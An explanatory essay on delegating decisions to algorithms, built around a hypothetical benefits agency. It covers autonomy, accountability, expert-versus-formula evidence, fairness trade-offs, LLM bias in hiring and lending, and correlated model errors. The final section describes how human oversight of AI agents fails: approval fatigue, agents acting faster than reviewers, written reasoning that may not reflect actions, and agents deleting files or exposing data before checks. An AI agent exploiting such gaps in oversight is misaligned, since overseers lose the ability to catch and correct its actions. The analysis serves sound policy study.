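# Delegating decisions to autonomous algorithms: moral agency, human control and the trade-off with efficiency and fairness

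## What does it mean to hand a decision to an algorithm?

Delegating a decision to an algorithm means giving a computer system the authority to settle a question that a person or office would otherwise settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), computer systems in a number of countries handle much of the decision-making on student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns. Supporters expect faster, cheaper and more accurate decisions, with less bias. Skeptics ask who will answer for the results and what will happen to human intervention, a person's actual power to examine, change, stop or reverse a system's decision before or after it takes effect. A related term, controllability, is the degree to which people can foresee, steer, stop and undo what a system does.

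Handing a decision to an algorithm means letting its output settle the matter, as when an office lets a spreadsheet's total of a claimant's income stop a payment. A caseworker who only uses the spreadsheet to add up the income is still making the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar distinction: delegation goes beyond splitting a job into parts because it also assigns authority and responsibility. It describes responsibility as passing to whoever takes on the task, human or machine. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) is more guarded. It treats automation as delegation from someone capable of accountability, meaning a human, to a machine, and points out that delegating remains the human's own act. This narrower definition is safer because it recognizes that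 authority passes to the system but leaves open whether any responsibility does.

### A benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency decides in 200,000 cases a year whether to suspend someone's payment. Its caseworkers are wrong in 10% of cases, and an algorithm would be wrong in 6%. Switching to the algorithm would reduce the agency's mistakes from 20,000 a year to 12,000.

The 8,000 is a net figure. If caseworkers and the algorithm err independently, the algorithm would avoid 18,800 of the caseworkers' errors but make 10,800 new ones in cases a caseworker would have gotten right. If their mistakes overlap to a different degree, the 10,800 could be anything from zero to 12,000. The error rates also combine stopping the payment of someone who should have it with paying someone who should not, a difference that matters a great deal to claimants.

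The agency could bring in its algorithm in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the caseworker does | If the caseworker does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Scores or flags the case | Decides | The payment continues |
| Decision with human approval | Proposes a suspension | Confirms or rejects it | The payment continues |
| Decision under human supervision | Suspends the payment | Watches, and can halt or reverse it | The payment stops |
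| Decision without human involvement | Suspends the payment | Has no part in the case | The payment stops |

Advice and approval can look alike from outside because a caseworker makes the final decision in both. A caseworker who gets advice works out the decision from the file, which includes the system's score, while one who gives approval reviews a decision the system has already drafted. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought advisory tools, which use AI to analyze food-assistance cases and flag possible problems, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

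Approval and supervision differ in what happens when a person does nothing. If an overworked caseworker never opens the file, the claimant keeps the payment under an approval rule but loses it under supervision. Even where no person takes part in the decision, an official may still be able to restore the payment afterward if the claimant appeals.

Engineers have ranked machines along these lines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely; the levels of driving automation are a later scale of the same kind. For AI agents, meaning software that takes actions such as clicking, buying or writing files, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five roles for the user, ranging from the operator, who directs the work,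 through the collaborator, consultant and approver, to the observer, who monitors it. They mainly argue that developers choose the level of autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if the task is simple and well defined.

Scales like this describe the user's position. In the benefits example, the user is the agency, so the scale doesn't describe the claimant's position. Two systems at the same level could treat claimants quite differently if one agency lets them appeal to an official who can overturn the result and the other offers only a telephone line.

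Loi and Spielkamp think the meaning of "fully automated" is unclear, since some human always controls and is responsible for the automation. They also deny that the label tracks what matters ethically. Software that only supplies risk scores to a criminal court may deserve more attention than software that translates foreign company news without human help. They seem right about the stakes, but the four arrangements are still worth distinguishing because they determine where a person could step in. That person may still fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

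### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People call a system autonomous for at least three reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In one sense of the word, common in robotics, an autonomous system is one that can run for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots qualify, as *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) notes, although they do one fixed job inside one building. Feng and colleagues imagine a software counterpart, an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large numbers of sums in the background with nobody watching.

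A system may also choose how to reach a goal. Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. In their example, someone doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. With a more agentic system, the person names the topic, and the system finds and sifts the papers. The person no longer specifies which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

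Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean self-government by reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with autonomy in this sense acts on authentic thoughts and motivations and can control their own behavior. This is the sense that bears on whether something could be a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and can appropriately be held responsible for what it does.

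A system can have one of these three kinds of autonomy without the others. The benefits algorithm might process all 200,000 files overnight without an operator while following steps that its programmers wrote line by line. A shopping assistant might work out for itself how to find a cheaper flight, then wait for its user to approve the purchase. Neither fact shows that the system governs itself by reasons. So an official who argues that "the system is autonomous, so the decision was not ours" is assuming, without argument, that a system that runs unattended also governs itself. Chan and colleagues, who want to call some systems agents, insist that doing so does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system.

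The same ambiguity affects reports of how far delegation has gone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, includes the statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if "autonomous" means self-governing, but it does not show how many decisions already take effect without anyone looking at them.

### Claims, duties, powers and answerability

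A decision about someone's benefits can be correct or incorrect, and it also changes what people owe each other. A normative relation is a tie of this kind between parties, and four types are enough for most purposes. The first three come from the vocabulary that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed in the 1910s.

If the agency owes a claimant a payment, the claimant has a claim against the agency, and the agency has a corresponding duty to the claimant. A power is the ability to change such claims and duties. For example, an official who validly suspends a payment ends the duty to pay, at least for a time. Answerability means being open to a justified demand to explain and defend a decision.

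An ordinary benefit suspension involves claims, duties, powers and answerability. Suppose a claimant misses a compulsory appointment because her child is in the hospital. She has a claim to her payment as long as she meets the conditions, and a further claim to have the caseworker consider her excuse. The caseworker has a duty to consider it and a power to suspend the payment. The claimant also has a power, because lodging an appeal obliges the agency to review the decision. The caseworker is answerable to her, so she may ask the reason for the suspension, and "you were rude on the telephone" is not an acceptable one.

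Before delegation, the claimant can demand a hearing and reasons from the caseworker. The caseworker's manager can also demand an explanation, and the caseworker can ask the manager for training and enough time to read the file. An appeal body can demand to see the file, and the legislature can question the head of the agency.

When an algorithm suspends payments without human involvement, the law can still treat the decision as the agency's. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision by a computer program as a decision of the head of the department, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. Under a rule like that, the claimant keeps her claim against the agency, at least on paper, and the agency keeps its duty to her.

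The claimant loses access to a person who has both the power to decide her case and the duty to listen to her. The official who answers the phone can read her the result but cannot change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as responsibility moving from "street-level" officials, who deal with the public, to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn law into code. They decided how the system would treat a missed appointment, perhaps years earlier, and they know nothing about her child. In most agencies she has no way to question them. If a private company wrote the software, the agency can make demands under its contract with the company, but the claimant is not a party to that contract.

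Loi and Spielkamp regard this as a defect in answerability. They argue that answerability is only formal when the public may question the administrator who uses a system but not the developer whose goals shaped it. They also see a problem when a human still makes the decision. In their example, a poorly trained personnel officer uses software to rank job applicants, unaware that it is unsuited to some of the posts. If asked for reasons, the officer can truthfully say that the ranking seemed the fairest and most accurate method in the time available, but no reasonable applicant should accept that answer. So even when an algorithm only advises, explanations can lose their value while every claim and duty stays in place.

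### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When a suspension turns out to be wrong, people ask who is responsible, and they may be asking any of three things.

Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses share at least three conditions: the person had some causal influence over the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to choose. Accountability is an institutional arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, that can impose consequences. Loi and Spielkamp use the word more broadly to include responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions, which include blame and lost business as well as legal punishment. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and it may exist without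 moral fault. An employer may have to pay for the damage a careless delivery driver causes, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well.

In the benefits agency, the three can apply to different people. A caseworker who approved a wrongful suspension may deserve little blame if the training materials were mistaken. The head of the agency still has to explain the suspension to the legislature. The agency may owe the claimant her back payments whether or not anyone there behaved badly. A programmer who knowingly skipped a test may deserve a good deal of blame but never have to account for it to anyone. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for a responsible party but nobody meets the conditions.

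### Delegation in late 2026

Private delegation has become much cheaper. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots, assistants that work inside ChatGPT, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Individuals previously needed a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta and the startup Instinct sell competing products. Dots combine the arrangements in the table. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples in which a Dot looks for suitable apartments on its own, but when it finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, it starts a refund request only "once you approve." Subscribers in the United States can approve purchases through a wallet feature, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT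 Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Emails deserve at least as much caution as purchases. Tomašev and colleagues list emailing an outsider among the acts that nobody can undo, along with making a financial trade or deleting a database, and want stricter safeguards for all of them.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018, is an older example from public administration. Under it, job seekers must search for work and attend appointments to keep their income support. At the last stage, an official judged whether someone who had repeatedly failed to meet these requirements had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse, the computer system cancelled the payment at once.

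Until April 2022 the law required that result. Parliament then changed a "must" to a "may," so that officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance to someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The agencies did not change the system, which went on cancelling payments without officials using their new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them in July 2024. A person had judged the excuse in every case. The agencies had automated only the next step, where officials now had the power to be lenient.

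On October 26, 2026, DEWR resumed two other kinds of decision that it had paused, and it expects to resume the rest in early 2027. One is to cancel a payment already on hold if the recipient has neither done what the department asked nor given a valid reason within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), a campaign group, objects in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that such cancellations can happen "without human oversight." DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* sets out the deadlines, the reasons recipients will receive and how they can ask for a review, but not whether an official or the computer takes the final step in cancelling a payment.

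## Do algorithms decide better, faster and more fairly than people?

In the benefits agency, an algorithm that makes 12,000 mistakes a year would replace caseworkers who make 20,000. Such an improvement is plausible. For about a century, researchers have compared experts with simple formulas at predicting what someone will do from the same information, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials should compare a proposed system with the way people actually decide, since neither is perfect. The cleanest test compares an algorithm acting alone with people who have no algorithmic help, although some of the best recent studies combine the two.

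### Experts and formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to see whether he could predict who would reoffend after release. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

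Burgess also compared a version of his rule with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. The rule was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted a violation, so it only matched the better psychiatrist on violations. But the psychiatrists could mark a man as uncertain, while the rule made a prediction about everyone.

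The psychologist Paul Meehl generalized such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information informally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula turns the rate of past outcomes into a forecast. He concluded that the formula would never do worse than the expert if both had the same data and the question had a short list of possible answers.

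Later reviews largely support him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found formal methods about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Recht's count, the formal method was clearly better in 46% of the 136 comparisons, the two were within about five percentage points in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A second review, from 2006, favored statistical methods in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts in 10%.

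Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl kept score. Suppose 100 claimants have identical files, and 70 of them have no valid excuse for missing an appointment. A rule that suspends all 100 is right 70 times. A caseworker who knows the 70% figure and picks 70 people to suspend will be right only 58 times on average, because nothing in the files tells the claimants apart. A method's score is its average credit over everyone it judges, and the credit for each person depends only on the prediction and what happened. People with the same recorded data get the same prediction, and the best prediction depends only on how often each outcome occurs among them. If the future resembles the past, no one can beat the rule that uses those rates without knowing something that is missing from the data.

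But which rule is best depends on the score S, and statistics cannot choose S. The rule that suspends all 100 people also stops payments to 30 who have a good excuse. If the agency counted a wrongful suspension as three times as bad as a wrongful payment, suspending everyone would give 90 penalty points and suspending no one would give 70, so the best rule would be to suspend no one.

Experts sometimes know something that is missing from the data. In Meehl's example, a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician would notice the broken leg, which the table leaves out. He replied that one can still check whether clinicians who make such exceptions are right more often overall, and the reviews suggest that they usually are not. For the claimant whose child is in the hospital, the practical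 question is whether the form has a place for her excuse. Recht points out that software can now use much more information than it could in 1954, because language models can process written notes. This weakens an older argument for keeping a caseworker, at least when someone has written the excuse down.

### Different officials, different answers

Part of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical, as when two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime. In a 1981 study, 200 judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three (UChicago News). In a study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years and the typical gap between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years (Next Big Idea Club,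 *Noise*).

Managers tend to underestimate how much expert judgments vary. Econlib quotes a passage of the book in which 828 chief executives and senior executives, asked how much similar expert judgments would vary, most often answered 10%. Insurance executives made the same guess about their own staff, but getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It* reports that when adjusters priced the same five cases, their figures differed by 55%.

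Asylum decisions in the United States can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Over six years, one judge in the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a nonpartisan data project. The judges did not hear identical cases, and nationality, legal representation and detention all affect the rates, as TRAC cautions in *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). But in an older analysis, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) adjusted for differences of this kind and still found large gaps. In 14 of the 19 courts it examined for one class of applications, an applicant was at least four times as likely to win asylum before the most generous judge as before the least generous.

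A conventional formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) bases much of his case for using algorithms in government agencies on this consistency. But consistency alone is a weak reason to use an algorithm. In June 2026, immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases. If nearly every judge denies nearly everyone, the judges must differ less than they used to, but that does not show whether they are right more often.

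Language models don't fully share the formula's advantage either. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how often models changed their judgment of a text after trivial changes to its wording, such as added social-media fillers. One Llama model did so about 12% of the time and a GPT model about 2%, and newer or larger models were generally more consistent. Even at a rate of 2%, such changes in a claimant's wording could alter 4,000 of the agency's 200,000 decisions a year.

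### Bail

The best-known modern comparison concerns American judges' decisions, made millions of times a year, to jail or release defendants before trial. Each decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

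No one can check such a simulation directly, because the records show what defendants did only if a judge released them. If a judge jailed a man whom the algorithm rates as safe, the judge may have been too harsh or may have seen something in court that the file left out.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because cases reach judges more or less at random. For example, lenient judges might release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm can then pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90. The outcomes of all 90 are known, so the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it has chosen better than the strict judges did.

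This works for decisions to jail more people than the lenient judges do, but it cannot show what would happen if defendants whom even lenient judges jail were released. A policy that jails 41.9% fewer people would release many defendants whose behavior after release nobody has observed, so that figure depends more on estimates. The simulation also rates judges on how well they predict crime, though judges may have other aims, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups equally. The researchers tested for these aims and still found large gains.

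Other work on judges' errors supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, notes that when stricter judges jail more people, they do not concentrate on the riskiest defendants. It also reports that, in the bail study, a model trained to predict what judges would decide reduced crime more than the judges themselves did. Such a model follows the judges' general policy without their case-to-case variation, so that variation was probably harmful. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

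But a risk tool that courts use may be worse than one that economists build for a study. *Man and machine* describes a comparison in which the recommendations of one court tool, the PSA, contained more errors than the decisions judges made alone. Following the recommendations would have meant imposing cash bail unnecessarily often.

Missing outcomes matter well beyond bail. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its losses reveal only the cases where it was too lenient. Similarly, the benefits agency may discover a wrongful suspension only if the claimant appeals. If it counts only successful appeals as errors, it could easily report an error rate of 6% when the true rate is higher.

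### What the algorithm is asked to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a serious racial bias in a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Algorithms of this type affected millions of patients. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated that cost as a measure of need, but the health system spent less on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and had more signs of uncontrolled disease. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

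The algorithm might have predicted costs very well, but its designers had picked the wrong thing to predict, so a more accurate model of costs would have left the bias in place.

The benefits agency wants to find claimants who have no valid excuse, but its records show which claimants caseworkers suspended in the past. An algorithm could agree with those records 94% of the time and still copy any unfairness in them. The agency might not notice that the algorithm's 6% error rate measures disagreement with caseworkers, who are themselves wrong in 10% of cases.

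Sunstein accepts that discrimination can enter through the data or the choice of target, but still thinks well-built algorithms could reduce it. The health case gives him some support, because once Obermeyer and colleagues had found the fault, the remedy was to change what the software predicted. Changing how thousands of doctors and nurses judge need would be much harder. But they could find the fault only because they had evidence of how ill the patients really were.

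### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, an agency has to decide what equal treatment means. Two standards became prominent in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A score is calibrated if, in every group, it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that 60% of people with a 60% score have that outcome. Error rates are equal if, in every group, the system wrongly flags the same share of innocent people and misses the same share of real cases.

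Both standards sound reasonable, but they generally conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, that is, when the groups have different base rates. In this invented example, the agency's algorithm estimates each claimant's probability of having broken the rules as either 60% or 10%, and flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
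| Broke the rules | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Rule-breakers among the flagged | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rule-breakers among the unflagged | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Innocent claimants wrongly flagged | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Rule-breakers missed | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but an innocent claimant in group A is four times as likely to be suspected as one in group B, and a rule-breaker in group B is four times as likely to avoid suspicion as one in group A.

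*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that the conflict is general. Let p be the share of a group that broke the rules, a the average score of those who did, and b the average score of those who did not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to b = (1 − a) × p/(1 − p). If a and b are the same in both groups, the equation can hold for both only if p is also the same, or if a is 1 and b is 0, which means the algorithm never makes a mistake.

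*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution. An agency can keep the scores calibrated and require equal error rates only of the decisions it bases on them, as the paper shows for COMPAS. In the table, though, the agency could do this only by treating some people with the same score differently because of their group or by introducing extra mistakes for group B, and it would need to justify either policy to the people affected.

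The same arithmetic would apply to a caseworker whose estimates were calibrated, so none of this is a reason to prefer caseworkers. But few caseworkers leave the records needed to fill in the table, so the conflict stays hidden.

### Language models in hiring, lending and public services

The older studies mostly concern formulas that use a fixed set of facts. Institutions are now trying language models, which can read a file or hold a conversation, and the results vary considerably by task.

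Some of the strongest evidence in favor of algorithms comes from job interviews. In a trial by Jabarian and Henkel, applicants for customer-service jobs spoke with either an AI voice interviewer or a human one. Across 53,660 applications, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 18% more people started work and stayed at least a month, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). People still evaluated the interviews and made every hiring decision, so the employer had delegated only the questioning.

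*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and only some recruiters saw the report from it. Of the candidates those recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed a final interview, compared with 29% of the candidates whom other recruiters chose using resumes and a resume score. The hiring manager did not know which group a candidate came from. The second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Both experiments covered junior technical jobs, where resumes are least informative, and neither measured how well people performed once hired.

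*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations and on a copy of each. The copy had the same income, debts and loan, but its neighborhood details came from a mostly white area with similar relative income. Three of the models rejected the original significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of their copies. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it rejected both versions, it tended to list more reasons against the original. Telling the models to ignore neighborhood did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

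These were small models from 2024, and better ones may behave differently. Human lending records also show racial gaps. In 2023 American lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which such gaps persist after adjusting for credit score, income and debt. The audit shows that switching to a language model does not guarantee that bias will be removed, but it cannot show whether the models are worse than loan officers.

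The evidence in favor of language models is weaker in public services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had them rank households by their need for homelessness services. The rankings were almost unrelated to those of the official scoring systems and predicted caseworkers' decisions no better than the official scores did. For families and young people, though, neither the models nor the official scores predicted caseworkers' decisions, so it is hard to know who was right. On disability certification, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found the same inconsistency in experts and models, whose decisions to grant benefits were unrelated to their own judgments of how well the person functioned. In *Edustories* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the outcomes of real classroom interventions 57% to 64% of the time, and language models did so 46% to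 58% of the time.

Language models also appear less swayed by sympathy than people are. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional framing to cases that a rule should settle and found almost no effect on language models' decisions. The effect was 0.003 on a scale where experiments with people typically find 0.3 to 0.8, although the people had faced different cases. *Judge AI* (2026) likewise predicts that language models will stick to the letter of the law more than human judges do, since they learn from the official account of how courts decide. The paper also discusses a view that human judges' tendency to depart from the letter of the law, an apparent weakness, is a strength. If the rules already list a medical emergency as an excuse, the claimant with a child in the hospital is better off with a decision-maker that ignores how movingly she writes, but if they don't, she needs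 one who is willing to make an exception.

### Speed and cost

Software can decide much faster than people. In *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), language models chose between pairs of invented job candidates 121,600 times per model, and the final run took about 24 hours on a single high-end processor. Even if that run covered only one model, it made more than 5,000 choices an hour. At that rate, the benefits agency could decide its 200,000 cases in about 40 hours. In practice it would take longer, because its files would be longer than these short profiles and it would still have to gather evidence, notify people and hear appeals.

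People can also decide faster. American immigration judges completed more than 14,000 asylum cases in June 2026, about twice the usual monthly number under President Biden. TRAC's figures show that they also denied far more of them. The figures do not establish that haste caused the denials, but cases per month is a poor measure of how well a court works.

Financial savings are harder to measure, partly because an institution can save money by making other people do the work. An employer that counts only its recruiters' hours would miss the time applicants spend and the applicants who drop out. In both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, the AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 75% of the applicants invited never completed it. The 1,108 who finished it in the first experiment spent between 550 and 740 hours on it in total, and most of them did not get a job. In a separate trial that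 Aka and colleagues cite, a compulsory AI interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

Many of the savings for governments are still promises. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes the US Department of Homeland Security presenting its pilot projects as a way to get better service from fewer resources, and the Canadian government describing its partnership with the developer Cohere in similar terms. The paper also raises the concern that agencies will use LLMs to restrict access to services and justify further cuts, in which case lower spending might reflect fewer people getting help.

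### The same mistake, again and again

Caseworkers' mistakes vary partly from person to person, whereas a single algorithm applies the same flaws to every claimant. One caseworker may be too harsh about missed appointments and another may misread medical letters, so a claimant who gets a bad decision from the first may do better with the second.

Suppose the agency's 200,000 cases come from 50,000 claimants, each of whom it reviews four times a year. If caseworkers err at random in 10% of reviews, about 17,200 claimants suffer at least one mistake, but only about five suffer a mistake in all four reviews. Now suppose the algorithm's errors depend entirely on some fixed feature of a claimant, such as an irregular pattern of work. Its 12,000 mistakes then fall on 3,000 people, each of whom gets the wrong answer in all four reviews. Far fewer people are harmed, but those who are may lose their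 income for a year. Real cases lie between these extremes, since caseworkers share prejudices and claimants' circumstances change.

Offices that use different algorithms can still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying better models could leave an economy with fewer independent second opinions. People seem to be more varied. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed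 on legal questions much more than models did.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm ranks applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% (0.75 to the 20th power) would have got none. Some of this gap is reasonable, because fully independent rankings would ignore who is qualified. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants gain on average from uniform rankings, because those with several offers have more choice and firms hire about as many people overall.

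Bone and colleagues tried to determine how far hiring models reject the same applicants because they agree about merit, and how far because they share biases. They tested ten models before and after post-training, in which developers tune a model to be useful and follow instructions. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models would choose a rival more often than not. Post-training made the models better at matching candidates to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants shut out from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, while the differences between groups came from bias, mainly against older people. The models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Human employers also discriminate, but Bone and colleagues cite a large study of American firms which found that racial discrimination varied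 widely between employers, so an applicant rejected by one could try another.

A mistake that recurs in the same kind of case is easier to find than 20,000 scattered ones, and a single change to the software can correct it for everyone, but the agency has to look for it. If the 3,000 claimants with irregular work give up after the first suspension and never appeal, the agency will have a record of 3,000 closed cases and no complaints.

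## How do people lose control when they intervene less?

The agency could correct its algorithm for all 3,000 claimants at once, but only if someone there notices the mistake. That depends on how much time staff have for each file and whether they still know how to judge one.

### Time for each case

Suppose the agency keeps ten reviewers to check the algorithm's decisions, each working 1,600 hours a year. Together they have 960,000 minutes, or 4.8 minutes for each of the 200,000 cases. If the agency cuts the team to two, they have about 58 seconds a case. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read it and record a result, which leaves no time to phone a claimant about her child in the hospital.

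Each of the two reviewers checks 500 cases in an eight-hour day, and the algorithm has decided about 30 of those wrongly. Staying alert would be harder with a more accurate algorithm, because at an error rate of 1% a reviewer would be looking for five mistakes in 500 cases.

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers can check 48,000 files a year and two can check 9,600. If they choose files at random, the ten would come across about 2,880 of the algorithm's 12,000 mistakes and the two about 576. The two reviewers could still estimate the algorithm's error rate to within about half a percentage point, but more than 11,000 wrong decisions would stay in place.

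Checking every file quickly may be worse than checking a sample. If hurried reviewers caught half of the 12,000 mistakes but also overturned 5% of the 188,000 correct decisions, they would remove 6,000 mistakes and add 9,400.

In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and ask how many an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task and don't give a figure.

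Agents also produce intermediate steps within a single task faster than users can review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Checking only the finished work is not enough, because by then the agent may have deleted a file or made private data public.

### Opacity

More time helps only if reviewers can see how the system reached its result. A parole official could check Burgess's 21 factors by hand, but an agent's record may contain its written reasoning, the tools it used, the plans it dropped and the messages its components exchanged. Mitchell and colleagues write that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

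An explanation can even make a reviewer less critical. If a language model writes that a claimant "gave no valid reason," the reviewer can't tell from that sentence whether the model took the letter from the hospital into account. A reviewer with 58 seconds will probably read the explanation without checking the letter.

### Automation bias

Besides automation bias, reviewers are subject to anchoring: they agree with a suggestion more often if they see it before forming their own view. This especially affects a caseworker who approves suspensions, because the proposed suspension is the first thing in the file. Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

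In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. Participants with access to its advice almost stopped declining, even if they had not asked for it. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

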